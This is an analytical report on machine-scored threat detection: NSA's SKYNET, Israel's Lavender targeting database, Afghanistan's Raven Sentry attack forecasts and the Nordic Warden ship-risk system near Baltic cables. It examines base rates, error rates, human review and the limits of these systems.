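### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide shows his photograph and a number from the US government's terrorist database, labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and mentions that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, "absolutely" denied belonging to either group and later told The Intercept that bugging journalists was immoral. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) said the suspicious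 pattern looked like a reporter's normal contact with sources.

Zaidan was already under suspicion before SKYNET flagged him. As The Intercept noted, the database number implies that the government already had a file on him. But if that earlier entry was based on the same meetings and journeys as the score, it does not corroborate the score. The analysts presented Zaidan as an example of what SKYNET could do, which suggests they saw the match as a success.

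Hosni and Vulpiani concede that the result was not utterly wrong, since a journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders is "linked" to them. In a letter of May 2010, which US forces later found at the compound in Abbottabad, bin Laden warned that journalists, especially Zaidan, might be under surveillance without knowing it. An agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders would have had reason to watch Zaidan's phone even if it knew he was innocent. The program could not distinguish a reporter's links to al-Qaeda from a courier's, because reporters and couriers make similar journeys.

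There are reasons to treat SKYNET's output as a list of leads. Couriers are more useful alive because they can be followed to the people they serve, and the CIA found bin Laden partly by tracking a courier's calls. Nextgov acknowledged that SKYNET might have been used only for surveillance. The second set of slides also ends with human analysts evaluating the travel reports and deciding which deserve attention.

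People who suspect that SKYNET's output was a list of targets usually quote Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) also quotes his next sentence, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." Hayden was apparently contrasting foreign operations with the collection of Americans' phone records. His remark confirms that the United States used phone data in deciding whom to kill, but it has no stated connection to SKYNET.

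The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. It isn't publicly known whether SKYNET went beyond this trial or contributed to any drone strike, or what happened to the people in the top 500. Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, but it based this on the false alarm rate, not on any identified death.

### Lavender's 37,000 names

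The reporting on Lavender describes how a lead became a target, a step nobody has documented for SKYNET. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find people to kill.

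By their account, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It learned the traits of known operatives, looked for them in everyone else (Fortune, 2024), and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on the army's score threshold and its definition of an operative. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, whose phone use might well resemble that of militants paid by the same organisation.

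The officers also said that little checking followed. An archived copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database quotes one who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, a single officer could get through all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. With so little time for each name, officers were likely to accept the system's judgment, a tendency known as automation bias.

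The army reportedly accepted this after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding 90% of them correct. If the same share held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) mentions having the same name as a Hamas member and inheriting a phone number as two of the causes of these errors. One officer defended the policy to Abraham by saying that there is no time in war to build a case against every target.

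Base rates explain most of the difference between Lavender's 90% precision and SKYNET's one in 2,000. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (August 2025) reports that Israeli military intelligence listed 47,653 people in Gaza, about 2% of the population, as active in the two armed wings. If 3,700 others were wrongly marked, Lavender's false alarm rate was about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% in SKYNET's test. The comparison is rough, since the two lists may define membership differently, but it shows how a method that would be hopeless for finding a few couriers could look accurate in Gaza.

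The 90% figure also depends on what the army counted as a correct answer. It reportedly measured affiliation, which alone does not make someone a lawful target. A person may be targeted as a member of an organised armed group, or while directly participating in hostilities, when a civilian temporarily loses protection from attack. A police officer on Hamas's payroll might count as correctly identified by affiliation without meeting either legal test.

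Wrong marks were especially dangerous because the strikes that followed could also kill family members and other civilians. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people so that the army could strike them when they were at home with their families. According to +972 Magazine, the army had authorised strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians when targeting a junior operative and more than 100 when targeting a senior commander.

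### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

A longer statement, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, sets out the procedure. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander assesses the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike. Inclusion in Lavender "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify a target.

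Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets this denial against the views of critics, some of whom have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". Part of the disagreement arises because the army describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The database could be nearly the whole basis for a strike in practice without breaking the rule that it can't be the sole basis. The main dispute is whether an officer who confirms that the target is male has made an independent examination. The army has published nothing that would help settle this, such as records of rejected names.

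The two accounts do contradict each other on whether the army uses software to predict who is a militant, and the army's account looks weaker. Abraham's investigation cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The lecturer described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to lists of known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. In the longer IDF statement, the army does not repeat its claim that it has no such system and denies only that any tool selects targets autonomously.

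Outsiders have had little success checking the Israeli army's digital tools. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the army detailed questions about them in May 2024 and got no reply. The organisation did find that the army had left personal information, along with the surnames of the largest families in each block, in the source code of its public evacuation website.

The 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian does not mention Lavender, but it is relevant to whether the army could have learned from cases where people were wrongly marked as militants. The intelligence database it drew on listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the Gaza Health Ministry's count of all deaths was 53,000. On those figures, 83% of the dead were civilians. The true number of dead militants is probably higher, because the database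 omits fighters the army could not name, but the ministry's total is probably too low as well. The army did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but later called them incorrect without explaining why.

Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from these numbers, because the civilian dead include both men who were wrongly marked and neighbours killed alongside men who were correctly marked. Before the database came into use, the army relied on commanders' estimates, and an intelligence source said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". An army that records the dead as militants by default will rarely discover that it marked someone wrongly. The database is an improvement because it links each confirmed death to a specific piece of intelligence, but it tracks militants the army has killed, not people it has killed by mistake.

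### Why civilians in a war change their phones

*Governing others* (Aradau and Blanke, 2017) cites SKYNET in arguing that security agencies now define the outsider as an anomaly and no longer as an enemy. SKYNET fits this argument only partly because, according to its slides, it looked for phones similar to the seven couriers' phones. Even the most unusual phone in Pakistan would have scored low if it was unusual in a way that the couriers' phones were not.

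Unusual behaviour is one of many traits that affect the score. SKYNET's analysts looked for people who frequently swapped handsets and SIM cards. The evidence for Lavender is less direct because nobody has published its list of features. Abraham's investigation cites a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, writing under the initials Y.S., which describes a similar "target machine". The book says that traits such as changing phones every few months, changing address often, and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant would raise a person's rating.

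Militants do these things to avoid surveillance, but civilians in a war do them too. They lose phones when they flee or their homes are destroyed, borrow from relatives, buy second-hand, and switch SIM cards to whichever network still works. They turn phones off to save the battery when the power is out. Displaced families change address, and may join a WhatsApp group to find out where there is bread without knowing who else is in the group.

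War can make a habit such as changing phones much weaker evidence that someone is a militant. Suppose 2% of a population are militants, and that in peacetime 60% of militants but only 5% of everyone else change phones within a few months. Someone who changes phones then has a 20% chance of being a militant. If war raises the share among everyone else to 40%, the chance falls to 3%. A program trained before the war would still treat the habit as strong evidence, and would apply it to eight times as many civilians.

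Phone changes also cause a simpler error. Because the score is attached to a phone, a strike based on it kills whoever is holding that phone. If a militant gives a handset to a cousin, the system may attribute the militant's whole pattern of life to the cousin.

### The SIM cards of October 2023

On the night before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters in Gaza activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let them use Israeli networks once they had crossed the border. Israeli intelligence noticed the activity, but the officers in charge concluded that an attack was not imminent.

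The Israeli broadcaster Channel 14 reported in February 2024 that about 1,000 SIM cards had been activated at the same time. The army and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, said in a joint statement that only dozens had been activated, and that the cards had also been activated on earlier occasions. No attack had followed those activations, so an exercise seemed more likely. In the early hours of 7 October 2023, Shin Bet warned other agencies that the cards might point to an attack and sent a small team south, enough to counter a raid by a few gunmen. The army did not reinforce the border in time. The attack began at about 6.30 a.m. and killed about 1,200 people.

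The officers' reasoning resembled the base-rate calculation, and a low probability of attack may have been a fair estimate. But the decision also depended on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless night alert, and the alert would prevent most of that harm, then it is worth waking the troops at any probability above roughly 0.1%. The officers reportedly also considered the risk that visible movements might reveal to Hamas what Israel could detect.

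The risks are reversed for a strike on a family home, because acting on a false alarm kills people and waiting often does little harm. Yet if Abraham's sources are right, the same army later treated a score and a 20-second check as enough to bomb a house.

The army published the findings of its inquiries in February 2025, and Shin Bet released a summary a week later. Both traced the failure to causes that predated the SIM cards by years. The army had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault but judged it beyond the group's abilities. It assumed that intelligence would give warning of any large attack, so it kept few troops behind a border fence equipped with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns. Shin Bet also criticised the reliance on the fence, and said it had struggled to run human sources in Gaza. In November 2025 a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed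 the army's inquiries, concluded that the army had failed to give a warning despite having exceptionally good intelligence.

Some of the best warnings had come from people. In July 2023, after watching a Hamas exercise, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 wrote to colleagues that it closely followed the assault plan, The New York Times reported late that year. A colonel praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary.

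## Raven Sentry: warnings of attacks in Afghanistan from public data

Raven Sentry was a warning system that US intelligence officers built in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021. It estimated how likely insurgents were to attack a district centre or provincial capital in a given period. Unlike SKYNET and Lavender, it scored places rather than people, so it didn't put anyone's name on a list, but a wrong score could still waste a patrol or leave a town exposed.

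The main account is Thomas Spahr's *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. Spahr, an army colonel, had served on the intelligence staff of the NATO mission in Kabul, where the project's small team worked, so his article is well informed but not independent.

The United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw from Afghanistan, and its force there shrank from about 13,000 at the end of 2019 to 2,500 by January 2021. As bases closed, it lost patrols, sensors and contact with local informants, but attacks did not fall in proportion. The US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction counted more than 8,000 attacks in the last three months of 2019. Public data, unlike informants, did not depend on having soldiers nearby.

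### From a pattern to a warning

The system used records of past attacks, the weather, the calendar, press and social media reports, and commercial satellite images. According to The Economist's 2024 report on the project, attacks on district and provincial centres were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, less than 30% of the moon was lit and it was not raining. Spahr also found that some attacks closely repeated ones on Soviet forces in the 1980s, in the same places and at the same time of year.

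The inputs on history, weather and the calendar give the rate of attacks to expect in a district in a given week. Press reports, social media and satellite images can show when a week departs from the usual pattern. Only detecting such departures is anomaly detection in the strict sense, and a warning could come largely from the expected rate.

This example uses invented numbers to show how such inputs can combine, though the actual model may have worked differently. Suppose insurgents attacked a district in four of the past 200 weeks, so the odds of an attack in an average week are 1 to 49. Warm, dry, dark weeks are three times as common among weeks with an attack as among the others, so in such a week the odds rise to 3 to 49, or a probability of 6%. Local people then post a burst of messages about armed strangers. If such bursts are four times as common before attacks as at other times,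 the probability rises to 20%. A satellite image then shows vehicles at a place where earlier attackers gathered. If such sightings are five times as common before attacks, the probability reaches 55%.

No single input in this example would justify a warning. But as with tips, the multiplication is valid only if the inputs are independent, and a newspaper may have based its story on the same posts. The satellite image is more valuable because it shows the vehicles directly and doesn't depend on rumours.

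### What the 70% counted

By October 2020 the system was about 70% accurate. According to The Economist, this meant that when the model gave an attack its highest probability, 80% to 90%, an attack followed 70% of the time. Spahr judged that the system performed about as well as human analysts, but much faster.

The 70% is therefore the precision of the strongest warnings, and three in ten of them were wrong. The figure leaves out attacks that followed a weaker warning or none, so the detection rate cannot be calculated from it. If the system issued 100 of its strongest warnings in a year and 70 came true, it would have caught 70% of attacks if there were 100 of the relevant kind that year, but only 7% if there were 1,000. The false alarm rate is also unknown, because it depends on how many warnings the system issued and for how many quiet district-weeks it correctly gave no warning.

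The meaning of the 70% figure also depends on what counted as an attack and how close in place and time it had to be to the warning. Afghanistan has roughly 400 districts, so 8,000 attacks in three months come to about one and a half per district per week. If any shot fired at a checkpoint had counted, a permanent warning for the most violent districts would have beaten 70% without any software. The team was concerned with attacks on district and provincial centres, which were much rarer, and this makes the result more impressive. How much more impressive depends on how well a simple rule, such as predicting attacks in the same places as last month, would have done.

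Public forecasting systems have been compared with the simple assumption that nothing will change, and their accuracy is modest. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) tests models that predict deadly violence in Africa month by month, for squares about 55 km wide. Clashes involving a state's forces occur in roughly 0.5% of these square-months. VIEWS, a leading system that uses political, economic and geographic data as well as past violence, had an average precision of 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Assuming no change scored 0.13. Von der Maase's model, which used only the record of past violence, scored 0.30.

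A forecast built on past violence tends to spread risk around places that are already violent. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at least 12 of the predictions were wrong.

Conflict is harder to predict in countries that have been peaceful for years. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that a country's risk of renewed fighting is close to 40% just after a conflict stops, but about 0.2% a month after ten years of peace. A model using only conflict history had an AUROC of 0.92 across all countries, but 0.53, barely better than chance, in countries with ten years of peace. Adding the topics of newspaper articles raised the score for these peaceful countries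 to 0.79. Fewer articles on some topics, such as trade and the economy, helped signal conflict.

These were forecasts for whole countries, but the same division probably applied to Afghan districts. Raven Sentry's history and weather data would have been most useful in districts that insurgents attacked often, where local commanders had little need of a warning. Its press reports and images would have mattered most in quiet districts. The overall 70% figure doesn't show how well the system did there.

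### How analysts used the warnings

In Spahr's account, a warning from Raven Sentry gave analysts a reason to look at a district sooner and to point other intelligence sources at it. People still judged whether the threat was real and how to respond. This human judgment was the main precaution against over-reliance, along with making sure users understood that the model could be wrong.

A human reviewer is a useful check only if they can tell good warnings from bad ones. The experiment with West Point cadets, described earlier, suggests that training may do more to stop people from following wrong AI advice than from rejecting correct advice. In the easier rounds, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, less than half the civilians' rate, but rejected correct advice in 44%, about the same as civilians. Some of those cadets may have relied on their own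 judgment. Still, an analyst who dismisses a correct warning can leave a town undefended, so a precaution aimed only at excessive trust could do harm.

As with the SIM cards of October 2023, the probability that justifies acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. It also depends on how often the response works. Mueller and Rauh calculated this threshold for preventing wars, assuming that an intervention costs $1 billion and a war $100 billion. Intervening is worthwhile at a war risk of about 5% if one intervention in four succeeds, but the threshold rises to nearly 20% if one in 20 does. A 20% chance of an attack might therefore justify doubling the guard on a district centre but not flying in the only reserve force.

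### Scoring a warning that someone acted on

If a correct warning leads a garrison to double its guard and the insurgents call off the attack, the records show a warning with no attack, just as they would after a false alarm. Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence* that one can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster. Grønning and Stenslie, of the Norwegian Intelligence School, add in KCSI's *born to warn* that such apparent false alarms can make agencies more reluctant to warn and leaders less willing to listen.

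Precautions taken after a warning could have affected Raven Sentry's score. If the model's strongest warnings meant an 85% chance of attack on average, about 85 attacks should have followed every 100 warnings, but about 70 did. The model's probabilities may have been too high, or they may have been right and precautions stopped about 15 of the expected attacks. The accuracy figure fits both explanations equally well. Precautions can also lead to more attacks, since reinforcements sent to a threatened district give insurgents more convoys to ambush.

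*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the mathematics of forecasts that change what they predict. If the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is announced. For example, suppose commanders take no precautions when the forecast is 0%, which leaves an 80% chance of attack, and take more precautions as the forecast rises, so that the chance falls steadily to 20% at a forecast of 100%. A forecast of 50% then results in a 50% chance of attack.

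Military decisions are often less gradual. If commanders send a whole company when the forecast is above 60% and nobody otherwise, the risk is 20% after any forecast above 60% and 80% after any other, so no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasting the result of each possible response instead. The analyst would report an 80% risk without the company and a 20% risk with it, and both numbers can be right whatever the commanders do.

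The warnings are hard to check because, if commanders always respond, nobody learns whether the 80% figure was correct. The cleanest test would be to ignore some warnings at random, but no commander could defend that to the people in the district. A weaker test is to look at warnings that arrived too late or when no troops were free. A shrinking force probably had many of these, but they would not be a fair sample if commanders saved their troops for the most serious threats.

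In The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma*, the intelligence analyst Jacob Scheidemann suggests looking for traces of a cancelled attack, such as a group that stops communicating after an alert or a suspicious vehicle that returns to its base. Analysts would also record how likely they thought the attack was before anyone intervened. The traces are useful evidence if analysts decide beforehand what counts, because a vehicle can turn round for many reasons. The recorded probability is much weaker evidence because it comes from the people whose judgement is in question.

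Preventing attacks can also make the model less accurate once it is retrained. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that a model retrained on outcomes that an intervention improved will underestimate the risk without that intervention. In the example above, the records would show attacks after only 20% of the warnings that brought in a company. A model retrained on those records, without data on the reinforcements, would stop issuing warnings, no company would be sent, and the risk would return to 80%. The remedy is to record the response as well as the result, which requires good record-keeping during a war.

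### An enemy that changes its habits

Attacks in Afghanistan had seemed predictable to outsiders before Raven Sentry. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) used a public list of coalition deaths to forecast days on which insurgents would kill at least one soldier in a province. To estimate the *n*th gap between such days, they divided the first gap by *n*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* = 0.91 × log₁₀(first gap in days) − 1.25. If the first gap is 100 days, *b* is 0.57 and the tenth gap is about 27 days.

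The forecasts for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah matched events surprisingly well over several years. Part of the regularity may be an artefact, since the researchers estimated *b* and the first gap from the same fitted line, so their errors tend to be correlated. The formula was also far too coarse to be used to warn of attacks in a particular district in a given week.

Johnson and colleagues explain the shrinking gaps as an arms race in which insurgents often adapted faster than the larger army, but they doubt that insurgents could defeat the forecast by reading it. Everyone knows when rush hour is, they argue, and people still get stuck in it because of working hours and a limited number of roads. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use traffic to illustrate the opposite effect, in which an app predicts that a route will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

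Some of the patterns used to predict attacks are harder for insurgents to change than others. Insurgents who avoid dark nights lose their cover, and those who attack in winter have to cross cold mountains. Some recent attacks resemble those of the 1980s, which suggests that such constraints can last for decades. It is much easier to stay off social media, or to flood it with false reports of a coming attack. Spahr expects adversaries to learn to deceive AI systems and corrupt their data, much as Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to blind aircraft sensors. A warning based mainly on online chatter therefore deserves less trust than one based on weather and terrain, even if both were equally accurate last year.

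### After the withdrawal

Raven Sentry ended because the US military mission in Afghanistan ended. In August 2021 the Taliban captured most provincial capitals within about ten days, and the last US troops left on August 30. A model trained on separate attacks would have had few examples of such a rapid collapse.

The closest publicly known successor is SINBAD, a NATO pilot that looks for unusual activity in commercial satellite images. Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025) quotes the supplier, Planet, on a move from watching known targets to "proactive, broad-area anomaly detection". The system compares daily images of garrisons, ports, airfields and depots, including in Russia and Ukraine, with more than nine years of earlier data. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026) gives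 no accuracy figures and stresses that NATO is still finding out how useful the alerts are.

SINBAD has an advantage over Raven Sentry because an army preparing to invade must move fuel and vehicles that are hard to hide. But it has fewer examples to learn from, since its nine years of images include only one full-scale Russian invasion of a neighbour, while Raven Sentry had thousands of insurgent attacks. The software can learn what a normal week at a garrison looks like, but analysts have to judge whether unusual activity is for an exercise or a war.

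Dataminr, a US company, makes software that works in 150 languages and scans public posts, images, sound and the signals of ships and aircraft. In September 2026 the Pentagon awarded it a five-year, $318 million contract that covers warnings of world events for up to three million users. Its chief executive, Ted Bailey, said in Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* (2026) that NATO was about to start using the software too.

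Bailey said that the system reported the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran at 1.12 a.m. on 28 February 2026, three minutes before the official start of the operation. This is valuable as fast detection, but it is not a forecast. Bailey also said that the software then predicted disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, soaring oil prices and the deaths of senior leaders. Many people who followed the region would have predicted the first two once the strikes had begun. Three successes chosen by the seller are also weaker evidence than Raven Sentry's 70%, because there is no count of failed predictions.

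## Nordic Warden: scoring ships near Baltic cables

Nordic Warden is a British-led system that scores ships by the risk they pose to seabed cables and pipelines in northern Europe. Ships are easier to watch than phone users in Pakistan or insurgents in Afghanistan because most large ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS). This radio broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds, and anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal.

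The Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a military partnership of ten northern European countries, activated the Nordic Warden system at the start of January 2025. A week earlier, on Christmas Day, the oil tanker Eagle S had dragged its anchor across Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The JEF had already used the name for a month of patrols by 28 ships and six aircraft in June 2024. The patrols tracked 33 vessels and produced 99 intelligence reports, according to the JEF's *JEF Response Option NORDIC WARDEN contributes to the protection of critical underwater infrastructure* (2024).

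The UK government's launch statement, *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats to undersea infrastructure*, outlines the procedure. Staff at the JEF's headquarters in Northwood watch 22 areas in waters including the English Channel, the North Sea, the Kattegat and the Baltic. AI combines AIS with other data to calculate the risk from each ship that enters one of these areas. If the risk is high enough, the system tracks the ship in real time and warns JEF members and NATO. The JEF has also entered ships from Russia's shadow fleet into the system in advance. Ruitenberg (2025), in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia’s shadow fleet*, describes this fleet as hundreds of often poorly maintained vessels that Russia uses to evade sanctions.

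### From an alert to a "tipper"

Captain Dan Thomas of the Royal Navy, an operations chief at the headquarters, showed one alert from start to finish in the conference slides *Joint Expeditionary Force*. Operators use a display from the US company Palantir that shows cables, pipelines and a live AIS feed on a nautical chart. Each area has a geofence, a boundary on the map that triggers an alert when a ship inside it meets a certain condition.

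In the example, the tanker Blossom slowed below a set speed. An operator looked it up and found that it was bound for the Russian port of Ust-Luga and was on the UK sanctions list under an earlier name. The operator then found that its track for the previous 12 hours followed the expected course and that its longer voyage through European waters was also normal. The headquarters still emailed a "tipper", a short warning, to JEF members and NATO.

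Nothing in this example requires AI, since a fixed speed limit raised the alert and a person did everything after that. The government's risk calculation may happen in a part of the system that Thomas did not show, but the slides list machine learning as something the JEF was investing in, and they end with the question of how the JEF could use it better. The tipper also seems to have depended on the ship's Russian links, since its movements had turned out to be ordinary. A patrol that receives a tipper like this should know that, because a sanctioned owner is much weaker evidence of a dragging anchor than an odd track.

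By 3 February 2025 the headquarters was monitoring about 1,300 vessels of interest and had sent 50 tippers, or roughly three every two days. During those weeks a ship damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia. Thomas lists four suspected vessels. Sweden detained one, the Vezhen, and Norway detained another, the Silver Dania. If a single ship did the damage, at least three of the four did not cause it. The slides do not show whether any of the 50 tippers was about the ship responsible.

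### Learning what a normal voyage looks like

The JEF has not published its algorithm, but the usual methods for finding anomalies in AIS data are well known. A program first splits months of AIS records into voyages. It finds the places where many ships enter the area, stop, turn or leave, then groups voyages that link the same places into routes. For each stretch of a route, it records the usual speed and course and how far ships stray from the middle of the lane. It should preferably keep separate figures for each type of ship, since a ferry and a loaded tanker behave differently.

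A new ship's score measures how far it departs from those figures. Suppose tankers on one stretch average 11.5 knots, with a standard deviation of 1.2 knots. The standard deviation is 4 degrees for their course and 0.8 nautical miles for their distance from the middle of the lane. A tanker crosses a cable there at 7 knots, 3 degrees off the usual course and half a nautical mile from the middle. Its speed is 3.75 standard deviations below average, its course is 0.75 away and its position is about 0.6 away. The squares of these three numbers add up to a score of about 15, and about 14 of that comes from speed.

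If the three measures were independent and followed a bell curve, about one ordinary observation in 550 would score that high. Real speeds have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true share is probably larger. On a busy route, ships will reach this score fairly often without doing anything wrong. Most of the possible reasons for a high score leave other traces.

| Why the tanker may have slowed | What else an analyst might see |
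|---|---|
| Storm or ice | Other ships nearby slow down too |
| Waiting for a berth or a pilot | The port ahead has a queue, and the ship's arrival time has changed |
| Saving fuel | The ship has been slow for the whole voyage |
| Engine trouble | Speed drops suddenly, and the crew may report a fault |
| Dragging an anchor | Speed drops and stays low while the ship holds its course |

Engine trouble and a dragging anchor can look almost the same in AIS data. A dragging anchor slows a ship while its engine works as hard as before, but AIS does not transmit engine power, so the analyst has to ask the crew or send somebody to look.

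A ship's signal may stop because the ship is out of range, too many ships are transmitting at once, its radio has failed or someone has turned it off. A program can compare the gap with how often other ships' signals stop at the same place, and check where the ship reappears. A tanker that reappears after six hours, 60 nautical miles further on, has averaged 10 knots, so it probably kept going. If it has covered only 30 miles, it slowed down or made a detour during the gap.

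NATO has similar software called Mainsail. SWZ Maritime's *NATO uses AI to protect undersea cables* (2025) reports that it picks out ships that seem to leave their course to damage or spy on undersea infrastructure. According to NATO CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*, the alliance's maritime headquarters uses Mainsail every day.

### How often such alerts could be right

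Neither the JEF nor NATO appears to have published detection or false alarm rates, but the base rate can be estimated. Thomas counts four cases of ships damaging cables or pipelines with their anchors between 7 October 2023 and 26 January 2025, and quotes a Latvian commander who said more than 2,000 vessels may be on the Baltic at once. If 2,000 ships were at sea on each of those 477 days, there was about one case for every 240,000 days a ship spent at sea.

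Suppose the software wrongly flags a harmless ship on one day in 1,000. It would then raise two false alarms a day, or about 950 over the whole period. Even if it also caught all four real cases, only one flag in 240 would be correct. That is far too unreliable to justify boarding a ship, but a headquarters that works around the clock can handle two alerts a day if they are easy to check. A radio call asking the captain where the anchors are takes little effort, whereas NORAD had no such option with the objects it shot down in February 2023.

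Measuring the detection rate is harder because there are only four known cases, fewer than the NSA's seven couriers. Developers can add simulated anchor-dragging ships to real traffic data, but this has the same weakness as HAYSTAC's simulated anomalies.

Sound could help corroborate a warning about a ship without relying on AIS or the crew. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment on shore sends light down a fibre-optic cable and detects tiny changes caused by vibration. The cable-maker Alcatel Submarine Networks told a British parliamentary inquiry that this can detect threats two to three kilometres away and might give up to 14 minutes' warning. A ship covers three kilometres in 14 minutes at 7 knots, but in eight minutes at 12 knots. The inquiry's report, *Subsea telecommunications cables* (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, 2025), adds that the signal stops at the cable's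 first repeater, about 50 km from shore on long routes such as those across the Atlantic. The sensors might also reveal the positions of friendly submarines.

NATO is also testing ways to detect anchors by sound. Its research ship Alliance has posed as a suspicious vessel near undersea infrastructure, and Janes reports that researchers have detected the sound of an anchor being dropped on the seabed. They plan to study the sound of dragging next, which matters more because a ship may drop its anchor many hours before it reaches a cable.

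### Ships that do not broadcast

A ship can defeat any score based on AIS by turning AIS off. Other tracking coverage has gaps. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found that coastal radar reaches only 22% of the UK's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide where a coastal state controls resources but foreign ships may sail freely.

Commercial satellites fill some of the gap. Companies such as Finland's ICEYE fly radar satellites, which send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A steel hull shows up as a bright spot. Software compares the spots with AIS positions at the same moment. A spot without a match may be a ship that has stopped transmitting, but it may also be a warship, a small boat that need not carry AIS, or a wind turbine.

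Other companies detect ships by their radio emissions. A ship that has turned off its AIS usually keeps its navigation radar on to avoid collisions. The US company HawkEye 360 detects these radar pulses with satellites that fly in groups of three. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a pulse reaches one satellite 10 microseconds before another, the ship is 3 km closer to the first. That places the ship somewhere on a curve across the sea. Comparing arrival times at one of these satellites and the third gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross.

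Either kind of detection can direct a patrol ship or aircraft to a vessel, but the reported position is soon out of date. An hour after the satellite passes, a ship making 10 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles, an area of about 310 square nautical miles. After three hours, the area is nine times as large. An AIS track from before the ship stopped transmitting helps narrow the search, because most ships are still heading for a destination.

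### False positions

AIS has no built-in way to prove who sent a message. A crew can enter another ship's identity or broadcast an invented position, and someone on land can broadcast signals for a ship that doesn't exist. In June 2021, public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both still moored in Odesa. According to Thomas's slides, AIS blackouts and "spoofing" (broadcasting false data) are common in the shadow fleet.

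Jamming causes a different problem because it affects ships whose crews aren't hiding anything. AIS gets a ship's position from satellite navigation, so a transmitter on shore that drowns out or imitates the satellite signals can corrupt the positions of every ship in the area. An analyst can often recognise this because many ships appear to jump at the same moment, sometimes onto land. A single ship that appears to cover 40 nautical miles in ten minutes also has a false position, since that would require a speed of 240 knots.

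Jamming and spoofing both undermine anomaly detection, but careful spoofing is more dangerous. Jamming floods operators with alerts, so they at least know something is wrong. A ship that broadcasts a plausible voyage along the usual route gets a low score while it is somewhere else. Radar can reveal the false position, but only if a satellite or patrol happens to be looking where the ship really is.

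Ships in the best-known Baltic cases did not need this kind of deception. The Vezhen was visible on AIS as it approached the damaged Latvian cable, and a ship can drag an anchor across a cable while broadcasting its true position.

### The Eagle S

A high risk score cannot show whether a ship damaged a cable, whether its crew meant to, or whether a court can try them. The Eagle S case shows that these are separate questions.

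The physical facts were the easiest to establish. An AIS track can place a ship over a cable at the moment it fails, and investigators can then look for a drag mark on the seabed and a missing or damaged anchor. According to the summary of the court proceedings in EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), the tanker dragged its anchor for about 90 km and damaged five cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone. After it damaged the first cable, the Finnish authorities asked the crew about the ship's anchors. The crew gave false answers and sailed on, and the ship damaged the other four. The authorities then urged the ship to enter Finnish territorial waters, where armed units boarded it.

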